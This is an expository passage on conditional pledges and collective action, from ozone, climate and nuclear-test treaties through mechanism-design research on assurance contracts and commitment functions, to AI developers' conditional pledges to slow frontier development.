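| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 countries with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals | In force since January 1989, and every UN member has joined |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 countries, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force from February 2005, without the United States |
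| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force, with nine of the 44 missing |
| EU offer of a 30% emissions cut (2007, restated in 2009) | Similar efforts by other developed countries | Condition never met |
| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact (from 2006) | States with 270 of 538 electoral votes | 209 votes when Maine joined in April 2024 |

#### The Montreal Protocol

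The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its threshold for taking effect was easy to reach because a few large economies used most of the chemicals. Once met, the threshold gave other countries no reason to join, but the treaty gave them one by banning trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members.

Suppose that a trade ban costs an outsider in the six-country example 3 points for each member that refuses to trade with it. If five countries have joined, the sixth gets 7.5 by staying out and 17 by joining. A country does better by joining once at least two others are in, but with only one other member it still does better outside. The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a threshold of three then ensures that no country has to go first. Barrett describes the participation decision under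 trade sanctions in much the same way, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find in theory that linking trade to a shared good produces an assurance game at best.

A trade ban may also hurt the countries that impose it, so it works only if outsiders believe members will go through with it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that outsiders believed this of the Montreal Protocol's ban because members had their own reason to impose it, since production of ozone-depleting chemicals would otherwise have moved to non-members. By 2008 the members had never had to use the ban. When Russia threatened to break its obligations in the 1990s, an implicit threat to restrict trade was enough.

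The treaty's design may not work everywhere. Rich countries paid poorer countries' compliance costs, which made the threat of a trade ban seem fair. Replacing the chemicals was also fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. A comparable ban for greenhouse gases would have to cover almost everything countries trade.

#### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. It could take effect only once enough countries had joined and their members accounted for a large enough share of emissions. The emissions requirement prevented small states from bringing the protocol into force on their own, but it gave the largest emitters a great deal of power over whether it took effect.

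The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the threshold. After it rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries had about 64 per cent, and they needed 55. Russia had 17 per cent, so it could now block the treaty by itself. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, and Canada, with just over 3, could block it together.

Japan, Canada and Russia all gained from this. According to Barrett, Japan and Canada insisted on generous credit for their "sinks", mainly forests that absorb carbon, before they would ratify. He attributes this to their fear of losing industry to the United States, but they also had leverage because the others needed at least one of them to reach the ratification threshold. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for it to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin connected the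 two.

Kyoto also required little of Russia. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, and by 2005, after the collapse of Soviet industry, it was emitting 28.7 per cent less. It could sell the surplus to countries that were over their limits. The treaty met its threshold and came into force, but the countries whose membership was decisive had weakened its effect.

Members then had little reason to comply. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, with an extra 30 per cent as a penalty. But its limit for that period needed its consent, so it could ask for a looser one to cancel the penalty, or leave. By 2005 Canada's emissions were already about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal. Barrett contrasts this with the American steel tariffs of 2002, which broke trade rules. The European Union prepared to retaliate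 with tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted the American ones shortly before the European ones were due to start.

#### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). The 44 states were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation.

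Gungor (2026) reports in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* that 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it by August 2026. The treaty still cannot take effect, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

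Getting all 44 named states to join is hard even when each is likely to agree, and some of these states were never likely to agree. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries could still test. India objected to being listed and said during the negotiations that it would not sign.

A lower ratification threshold for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would not clearly have been better. A treaty that took effect without India, Pakistan or the United States would have bound mostly countries that had no plans to test, and some nuclear powers might have refused to negotiate on those terms. States have also largely observed the ban even though it is not in force. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons, although President Donald Trump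 has accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny. The missing ratifications still matter because the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect.

#### The European Union's offer

In early 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. It repeated this offer in 2009. Governments failed to agree on binding cuts in Copenhagen that December, and the Union never adopted the 30 per cent target for 2020.

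The European Union offered to cut its emissions to 30 per cent below the 1990 level, instead of 20, if others made comparable cuts. This gave them little reason to change course. Barrett takes the condition to mean that the others had to accept the same 30 per cent target. American emissions in 2005 were 16.3 per cent above the 1990 level, by Barrett's figures, so the United States would then have had to cut 46 percentage points of that level to obtain another 10 from Europe. Europe was starting from almost 8 per cent below, partly because industry in its new eastern members had collapsed. The Union did not define a comparable cut, which left it free to decide whether anyone had made one.

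Similar offers had failed before. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one, and dropped the plan when they refused. At Kyoto it offered a cut of 15 per cent if others matched it, and settled for 8. In the end, the Union's emissions in 2020 were more than 30 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. The extra cut was evidently easier than the offer had implied, which may be another reason the offer gave the Union little leverage.

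#### The American electoral compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact avoids the test-ban treaty's problem because it does not name the states that must join. It takes effect once any combination of states with a majority of the electoral votes has joined, so no single state can block it. Outsiders cannot undermine it either, because members with 270 votes can decide the presidential election for the whole country. The compact therefore needs no equivalent of a trade ban.

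The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact needs more states to take effect, and they will be hard to find. The 17 states that had joined by April 2024, along with the District of Columbia, all usually vote for Democratic presidential candidates. Together they had 77 per cent of the electoral votes required, but the last 61 have to come mainly from states where the majority party opposes the idea or states that benefit from the attention candidates now give to close contests.

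The compact can also lapse, because it governs an election only if its members hold a majority of the electoral votes on 20 July of that year. A state may leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next term has begun. A state therefore cannot back out after seeing who is winning the popular vote.

### Release clauses in the naval treaties

A restraint already in force needs a rule for what happens if someone breaks it or an outsider takes advantage of it. A release clause frees the parties from the restraint in that case. This can protect the others and deter cheating. Suppose two countries each gain 5 points a year while both hold back. If one secretly breaks the agreement, it gains 6 a year until the other finds out and stops holding back too, after which both get 0. With six years left, cheating gains more than complying only if it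 stays hidden for more than five years. In the final year, a country that cheats undetected to the end gains 6 instead of 5. Release is therefore a weak threat when an agreement is about to expire or detection is slow.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 therefore allowed a party to exceed its limits if it judged that an outside power's new ships endangered its security. That party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

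Because the clause allowed a limited increase, one country's worry did not have to end the agreement. But each party judged its own danger, and one increase could lead to two more.

Japan left the naval negotiations in January 1936. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed that March limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States then gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain got little from the clause because it could not wait for the deadline. It needed ships quickly and had already ordered 14-inch guns for them, so it had to keep the smaller size.

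The same treaty let its members exceed the tonnage limit if an outside power did so. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships, and Japan declined to tell them. They had rumours but no proof, and took the refusal as sufficient reason to act, though they did not know how far they needed to raise the limit. In June they agreed on 45,000 tons instead of abandoning limits, much as Barrett expects of parties that can renegotiate. Japan had in fact begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, the previous November. The outbreak of war in 1939 ended the arrangement.

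### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The nuclear powers' first pause in testing rested on public statements rather than a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but might resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both countries went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviet Union resumed in September.

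In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this had released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and the pause lasted almost three years. If the United States had resumed testing at once, the pause would have ended in its first week.

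The commitments loosened over time. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower said that the United States was now free to test but would give notice before doing so. France, which had taken no part in the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Because France was an American ally, Moscow could argue that a Western power had broken the condition, while Washington could answer that neither it nor Britain had tested.

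On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It cited the French tests and the Berlin crisis. The French tests were probably a pretext, since the Soviet Union had tolerated the first one for eighteen months. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while the test-ban talks were still going on.

The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in the autumn of 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a new series in the atmosphere. It had been released from the moratorium with almost no warning, and the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, gained several months. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect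 the others' explosions without inspectors on the ground. A party must give three months' notice before withdrawing from the treaty.

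## Mechanisms that turn conditional pledges into joint action

In the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, each nuclear power announced its own condition and decided for itself whether the others had met it. Economists and computer scientists have designed procedures that are less open to dispute. Every partner submits a pledge in a set form, and a rule fixed in advance determines from all the pledges what each partner must do. A pledge can be as simple as a single number or as elaborate as a computer program that reads the other partners' programs.

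Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each have four districts with locust eggs in the ground. A country loses 5 points for each district it sprays. Because locusts cross borders, each of the three countries gains 3 points for every district sprayed.

| Districts sprayed by A, B and C | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 0 | −8 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
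| 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A country gains 2 points by leaving one of its own districts unsprayed, whatever the others do. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, so no country sprays without an agreement.

### Refunds and bonuses

In an assurance contract, each partner pledges an amount, and the pledges take effect only if together they reach a target. If they fall short, everyone gets their money back. Some crowdfunding sites use the same rule, returning donations when a project misses its goal.

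Suppose the three countries set a target of 12 districts. Pledging carries no risk, as in a treaty that every country must join. A country that pledges its four districts gets 16 points if both others do the same, and 0 if either does not.

In 1989, the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed this rule in a model where everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. They showed that players will fund the project whenever it is worth more than it costs, provided they avoid pledges that can only hurt them and allow for one another's small mistakes.

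Less careful players can still fail, because a country that is sure another will refuse has no reason to pledge. A lower target also lets the countries disagree about how many districts each should spray. With a target of nine districts, pledging three each would give every country 12 points. If A and B pledge four each, C can pledge one and get 22 points, while A and B get 7 each. If all three pledge one, hoping to be in C's position, the total is only three and nobody sprays.

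In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays people who pledge if too few others do. Suppose an organiser promises 1 point to each country that pledged its four districts if the total misses 12. A country that pledges gets 16 if both others pledge and 1 otherwise, while a country that refuses always gets 0, so pledging is better whatever the others do. If all three countries understand this, they all pledge and the organiser never has to pay.

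The organiser has to pay if it misjudges a partner. Suppose C is far from the locusts' usual route and gains only 1 point from each district. Full spraying would then leave C with 12 − 20 = −8 points, so it should pledge only if it puts the plan's chance of success below 1/9, in the hope of collecting the bonus when the plan fails. Large bonuses also cause trouble when partners choose the size of their pledges. With the target of nine districts and pledges of three each, a bonus of more than 12 points would tempt C to pledge only two, so that the total fell just short of the target.

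Some laboratory evidence supports bonuses. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported in 2021 that bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by 50 per cent or more. Paying bonuses only to people who pledged early worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less.

### Offers that name their own conditions

In an assurance contract, somebody has to set the target. Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler published a design in 2018 that lets each participant set their own. Each person names a number k, meaning "I am willing to contribute if at least k of us do, including me" (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022, *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*).

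In one of its examples, five people each have 1 point, and every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each of the five. If everyone names five, all of them contribute and each ends up with 2 points. But if three people name three and the other two refuse, the three contributors get 1.2 points each and the two free-riders get 2.2. This is also an equilibrium. If one contributor withdrew, the other two would not contribute either, and everyone would be left with 1 point. A free-rider who joined would fall to 1.6.

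*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the design to partners who meet repeatedly and can act in several ways at once, such as cutting emissions and paying into a fund. In each round, every partner submits two statements of the form "I will do this much if the others do at least that much in total". The mechanism then picks at random from the outcomes that fit at least one statement from every partner. If there are none, everyone goes back to what they would have done without an agreement.

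The two statements let a partner propose something better without giving up what it already has. Suppose the three countries are spraying one district each. If A replaced its offer with "four if the others spray eight" but B and C did not make the same change, no outcome would fit all the offers and A would fall from 4 points to 0. With two statements, A can keep "one if the others spray two" and add the more ambitious offer. The countries continue spraying one district each until B and C also add the more ambitious offer, which makes full spraying possible.

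After each round, the rule rewrites everyone's statements to match the outcome it picked and announces only the revised versions. Oechssler assumes that partners expect the others to repeat the announced statements, and that they never submit an offer that could leave them worse off than they are now. Once everyone is better off than without an agreement, they all stay better off. If some change would help at least one partner and hurt nobody, there is always a chance that they will all propose it in the same round. Oechssler proves that the process can settle only on an outcome where no such change is possible, even if the partners know nothing about one another's preferences.

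The process may take a long time. If each of the three countries had a 1 in 10 chance of adding the offer of four in any given round, all three would add it in the same round only once in a thousand rounds on average. Even then, the rule might pick the old outcome. Oechssler suggests that where actions differ only in size, the rule should always pick the outcome with the largest total. That would remove the delay caused by the rule, but not the wait for all three to make the offer in the same round. Partners who can talk to each other could presumably avoid both.

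Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker used a related rule to raise money for Ukraine. Donors promised to give X euros if at least X people promised that much or more, so a hundred people who each promised €100 would give €10,000 in total. The campaign raised more than €60,000, which shows that people will use such a rule, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that the rule increased giving.

### Commitment functions and the largest joint action

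A partner may want to offer a whole schedule, such as one district if the others do a little and four if they do a lot. Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, lets each partner submit a function for this purpose. If a₋ᵢ stands for what everyone except partner i does, the function cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) gives the most that partner i agrees to do in return. A set of actions is compatible with the pledges if, for every partner,

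aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The rule then picks the largest compatible set of actions, and these become binding.

Suppose each of the three countries pledges to spray four districts if both others spray four, and otherwise none. Only two outcomes are compatible with these pledges: either every country sprays four districts or none sprays any. This ambiguity can leave partners with mutual conditions waiting for each other. Heitzig's rule resolves it by requiring the countries to carry out the larger outcome, which is four districts each.

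Pledges to match others can allow even more outcomes. If each country promises to spray as many districts as the less active of the other two, all three keep their promises whenever they spray the same number of districts, from zero to four. The rule again selects four each.

A largest outcome always exists because the rule accepts only functions that never fall when the others do more. Suppose (2, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 3) are both compatible with the pledges. Taking the higher number for each country gives (3, 4, 3). Each country's number comes from one of the two original outcomes, and the other countries now do at least as much as they did in that outcome. Its limit is therefore at least as high, so the combined outcome is also compatible. To find the largest outcome, a clerk could start with every country at four districts, lower any country above its limit to that limit, and repeat until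 no country exceeds its limit.

This restriction also rules out pledges that contradict each other. In an example from Bastianello and Ismail, one person will go on vacation if a second person goes, but the second will go only if the first stays home. No outcome satisfies both conditions. Heitzig's rule would not accept the second person's pledge, because it offers less when the first person does more.

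An appendix to *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* applies the idea to a package deal that leading industrial countries made at a summit in Bonn in 1978. Eight pledges would have produced the same deal. The United States would have promised to reduce its inflation, and Japan its trade surplus, whatever the others did. The other six pledges form a circle:

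- The United States cuts oil imports if France cuts tariffs.
- France cuts tariffs if Germany raises its growth.
- Germany raises its growth if Britain cuts tariffs.
- Britain cuts tariffs if Japan raises its growth and reduces its trade surplus.
- Japan raises its growth if Canada does.
- Canada raises its growth if the United States cuts oil imports and inflation.

If each government waited for the one it depended on, none of these six things would happen, but the largest compatible outcome includes all of them.

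#### Strong equilibria and the core

The rule picks the largest outcome that the pledges allow, but it cannot make anyone pledge more. Suppose each country pledges to spray one district if both others spray one, and none otherwise. Each gets 4 points, and no country can gain by changing its pledge alone, because the others would stop spraying if it offered less and would still spray only one district each if it offered more. If all three pledge nothing, again no country can gain by changing its pledge alone. Heitzig proves that the mechanism has an equilibrium for every outcome that leaves each partner at least as well off as without an agreement.

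Partners who can talk could do better by changing their pledges together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their choices together so that every member gains. One district each is not a strong equilibrium, because all three countries could switch to pledges of four and get 16 points instead of 4.

The core is a set of outcomes rather than pledges. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting without the others, while everyone outside the group did nothing. Full spraying is in the core because one country acting alone can get no more than 0 points, two countries acting without the third cannot both get more than 4, and no plan gives each of the three more than 16.

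Heitzig's main result is that the strong equilibria of the mechanism lead to exactly the outcomes in the core. Suppose all partners pledge to do their part of a core outcome if everyone else does theirs, and then a group of them changes its pledges. If the outsiders keep acting, the group's members must be doing at least as much as before, so they have gained nothing. If the outsiders stop, the group is on its own, and by the definition of the core it cannot make all its members better off.

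A core outcome can still be unfair. If A and B spray four districts each and C sprays none, A and B get 4 points each and C gets 24. This outcome is also in the core, because A and B cannot both do better on their own and C would lose by joining in.

The outcome with the highest total payoff may also lie outside the core. Heitzig gives an example of three countries cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where the country that suffers least from climate change can also make cuts most cheaply. By his formulas, the cuts that maximise the total payoff would give this country a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 without an agreement, so it would refuse unless the others paid it to take part.

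#### Finding the agreement

The mechanism is of little use if partners cannot find good pledges. Heitzig shows that they can find them by taking turns. Each partner picks its favourite among the outcomes that the others' pledges allow. It then offers to do as much as it can in every other case without ending up worse off than in that outcome. After each partner has done this once, the result is in the core. Partners who go first may later regret offering so much. In simulations with more cautious offers, nearly all of 100 runs came close to the core within 30 rounds.

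Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, suggest that countries could put conditional pledges into national law. One country might offer to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten a year. If three others then passed laws offering eight each, provided that the world total reached 30, the four countries' combined cuts of 34 gigatonnes would meet the conditions in every law. All four laws would take effect at once without a treaty.

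Their test with computer programs that learn by trial and error was less encouraging. In a simple game with two countries, the combined payoff was 1.442 without an agreement and could have reached 1.496. The programs reached about 1.47, achieving roughly half of the possible gain. Heitzig and colleagues blame the learning method supplied by the organisers of a modelling competition. They also note that a better offer brings no reward until the others have changed their own offers to match it, which would be a difficulty for people too.

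All-or-nothing pledges are also fragile. If A and B each pledge to spray four districts on condition that both partners do the same, but C offers only three, neither condition is met, and a shortfall of one district stops all the spraying.

### Contracts that react to the others' actions

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study pledges that respond more gradually, and suggest using smart contracts to make them binding. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers, and nobody can change it once it is in place. Each player deploys a contract containing a reaction function, a rule that sets the player's action for every combination of the others' actions, and deposits enough money to cover the most it might have to invest. A coordinating contract collects the functions, works out an outcome, makes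 the payments and returns what is left.

Here a player must do exactly what its function prescribes, whereas Heitzig's functions only set an upper limit. The outcome must therefore be a fixed point, a set of actions in which each player does what it promised to do given the others' actions. A set of functions may have one fixed point, several or none. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of functions by the fixed point they like best, and count the set as an equilibrium only if the same fixed point is best for everyone.

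Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that, with four or more players, this freedom allows an equilibrium to support any outcome, including ones that are bad for everybody. Players can choose functions so intricate that if any one player changes its function, no fixed point remains, which in the model is worse than any real outcome. To exclude such equilibria, they look for functions that are safe, meaning that a player never ends up with less than it could guarantee itself without any contract.

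For problems like the locust problem, they recommend matching the average of what the others do, rounded down. If all three countries adopt this rule, they can spray four districts each. Suppose C insists on spraying only three. A then sees an average of 3.5 and rounds it down to three, and B does the same. All three countries spray three districts and get 12 points each. C has lost 4 points by holding back, but cooperation has not collapsed as it did with the all-or-nothing pledges.

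Rounding up is more generous but works less well. A and B would round 3.5 up to four, so C would get 18 points by spraying three districts and only 16 by spraying four. Each country would therefore have a motive to spray slightly fewer districts than the others.

In the minimum-effort game, large groups without contracts tend to end up at the lowest investment level. The recommended function matches the lowest investment among the others, so a player who uses it never invests more than the partner who invests least. In theory, a large group of strangers could coordinate this way on their first attempt, but Gudmundsson and Hougaard did not test this with people.

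### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Pledges can also depend on what the others have pledged, regardless of what they later do. Partners can then reward each other for committing, but the reasoning can become circular. Suppose A promises to spray if B's promise will lead B to spray, and B makes the same promise about A. Working out what A will do requires knowing what B will do, which depends on what A will do. If B instead promises to spray only if A's promise will lead A to wait, there is no consistent answer.

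*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) sets out a model that avoids such circles, in which players choose from lists of commitment devices, such as contracts or instructions to a lawyer. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that these devices respond to which device the other player has chosen, not to what that device will do. Country A might choose device X, which commits it to spray if B has also chosen X and to wait otherwise. Once both countries have chosen, anyone can look up the result.

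A folk theorem shows that players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Kalai and colleagues prove one for two players who can make commitments. As in the later result by Bastianello and Ismail, the players can reach any such outcome, and a single set of simple commitment devices is enough. The theorem does not predict which of these outcomes they will choose.

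The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had shown in 2004 how computer programs could serve as the devices. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The best-known example cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If countries A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma and both submit this program, both spray. If B submits anything else, A's program waits, so B gains nothing by doing so. The program doesn't have to predict what the other will do, because it only compares the two texts. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

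Cooperation is very brittle when programs cooperate only if their texts match. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that two programs may both be designed to cooperate and still fail to do so because their texts differ in some trivial way. Even a program that always cooperates would fail the test, because its text is different.

Caspar Oesterheld found a more robust version, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on. The program runs the other program to see what it would do, then does the same. Two such programs could go on running each other for ever, so each has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without running the other. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. If B's program always waits, A's program sprays alone only 5 per cent of the time. A country that acts alone in the two-country example loses 4 points, so A loses 0.2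 points on average.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add that reading each other's programs does not help if the players are also hiding facts about the world. In their example, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong it is, but the inspectors would also see a weak point the rival could attack. The country therefore keeps them out, and the rival, which thinks the country is probably weak, makes a poor offer that leads to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that reveal the hidden facts only to a partner whose own device has committed not to exploit them, but they say present systems cannot do this.

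*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) avoids circular conditions by splitting the process into steps. All players announce what they propose to do, look at the combined plan, and then accept or reject it. The plan binds them only if everyone accepts, which has the drawback of giving every player a veto. Nobody has to disclose a strategy or a program. In the paper's simulations, learning programs that used this procedure earned more than programs trained with several other methods.

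### Tests with people

Most of the experiments have used simple pledges. Gürdal and colleagues tested one with 96 students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, who played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. As in the Hamburg experiment by Gerber and colleagues, each student received 20 points per round, and each point put into a common project gave every group member 0.4 points.

In each round, all players said whether they consented to an agreement and how much they would contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented. It required each player to contribute all 20 of their points in half of the groups, which gave each player 32 points, and 10 points in the other half, which gave each player 26.

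| | Agreement to give 20 | Agreement to give 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who consented at the start | About 80% | About 80% |
| Groups that agreed in more than half of the rounds | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Average contribution from round 3 on | At least 75% of the points | Under 50% of the points |
| Average payoff when the agreement failed | 21.8 | 23.7 |

The weaker agreement did worse partly because it required less and partly because players accepted it less often. Some who refused it offered to contribute more than the 10 points it required. Gürdal and colleagues think these players were trying to show the others that the group could do better. The weaker agreement was not a strong equilibrium, because all four players could have gained by moving together to full contributions. Without a binding agreement on full contributions, the offers faded after a few rounds.

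Players also learned to protect themselves by making the safest choice, which was to consent to the agreement but contribute nothing if it failed. Between 15 and just over 20 per cent of players did this at the start, and more than half did by the tenth round.

The experiment compares two agreements but includes no groups without one, so it cannot show how much the device itself raised contributions. Contributions in similar games usually decline over time without such a device, which suggests that it raised them a good deal. However, the Hamburg groups reached an agreement in only 57 per cent of rounds under a similar rule requiring all four players to join. The success of the stronger agreement in Istanbul may therefore be partly due to the players or the procedure.

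The evidence on pledges that name their own conditions supports the same conclusion. Reischmann and Oechssler compared groups with and without the mechanism, and Gürdal and colleagues report that contributions were higher with it. Groups using it mostly settled on efficient outcomes, as the theory predicts. Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Marco Casari and colleagues in which the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15 people. In all these experiments, a computer carried out the pledges.

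### Enforcement, observation and outsiders

Real partners have no such computer. If the three countries agree to spray everything and C secretly does nothing, C gets 24 points instead of 16. A penalty must exceed 8 points to prevent this, and it must be larger still if C might escape detection.

Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated ten thousand players on a grid who played in groups of five and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. Players could commit to cooperate, and the commitment took effect if enough of the group joined. Without penalties or rewards, commitments made cooperation no more common, or only slightly so, except when the required number of members was three. Fines for breaking a commitment helped most when they were heavy and nearly everyone had to join. Rewards for keeping a commitment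 worked whatever the required number was.

Smart contracts can enforce only what they control. A contract can pay out a deposit, but it cannot make a country spray, and confirming that the country has sprayed requires a reliable report. Heitzig and colleagues would rely on national courts, where citizens could sue a government that broke its own climate law. They accept that countries with weaker courts might need monitoring and sanctions. In their simulations, they assumed full compliance.

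The designs also need everyone who matters to take part on equal terms. Suppose C passes a law against spraying before the others have pledged anything. A and B can then get 4 points each by making an agreement without C, or 0 by refusing to act, so they go ahead and C gets 24. If A and B first bind themselves to spray only if C does too, C gets 16 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. Heitzig and colleagues recognise that a country with a faster legislature could gain an advantage by setting the terms first. The mechanisms avoid this race only if all the partners submit their pledges at the same time and none can commit itself beforehand.

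## What AI developers have pledged to do if their rivals do the same

Only a few companies, known as frontier AI developers, build AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their senior staff fear that AI will soon improve faster than anyone can make it safe. One response is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A pause is the extreme case. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, so some developers have said what they would do if their rivals did the same.

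| Statement or step | Does it depend on rivals? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Yes, on a rival's progress | OpenAI's principles of April 2026 do not repeat it |
| Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) | No | Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's current safety policy (2026) | In part | In force |
| Anthropic's statement on pausing (June 2026) | Yes, on other developers slowing down verifiably | Condition not met |
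| Employees' statement (July 2026) | Not a pledge, but a request to the US government | President Trump rejected a slowdown in September |
| Three-step plan by Anthropic's chief executive (September 2026) | The first step does not, the other two do | OpenAI said it would take the first step too |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Six companies signed, without agreeing to slow down |
| OpenAI's pause in training (September 2026) | No | OpenAI reports a competitive cost |
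| Anthropic's delay in training (November 2026) | No | Due to last until January at least |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

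OpenAI's promise to drop out depends on a rival's values and progress, but it requires nothing from the rival in return. It is meant for the end of a race, when a leader with a competitor close behind may feel unable to stop for safety tests. If the competitor has promised to drop out, the leader can take the extra months to test. But the leader has to be sure that the promise covers it, and the charter lets OpenAI decide which projects are value-aligned and how close they are.

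In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause as one of the ways it had tried to give itself the right incentives. The clause was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles*, by the company's chief executive (Altman, 2026), did not repeat it. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not specify a trigger or an action OpenAI would take.

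### Safety policies that look at competitors

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This central commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

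Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July 2026 version explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

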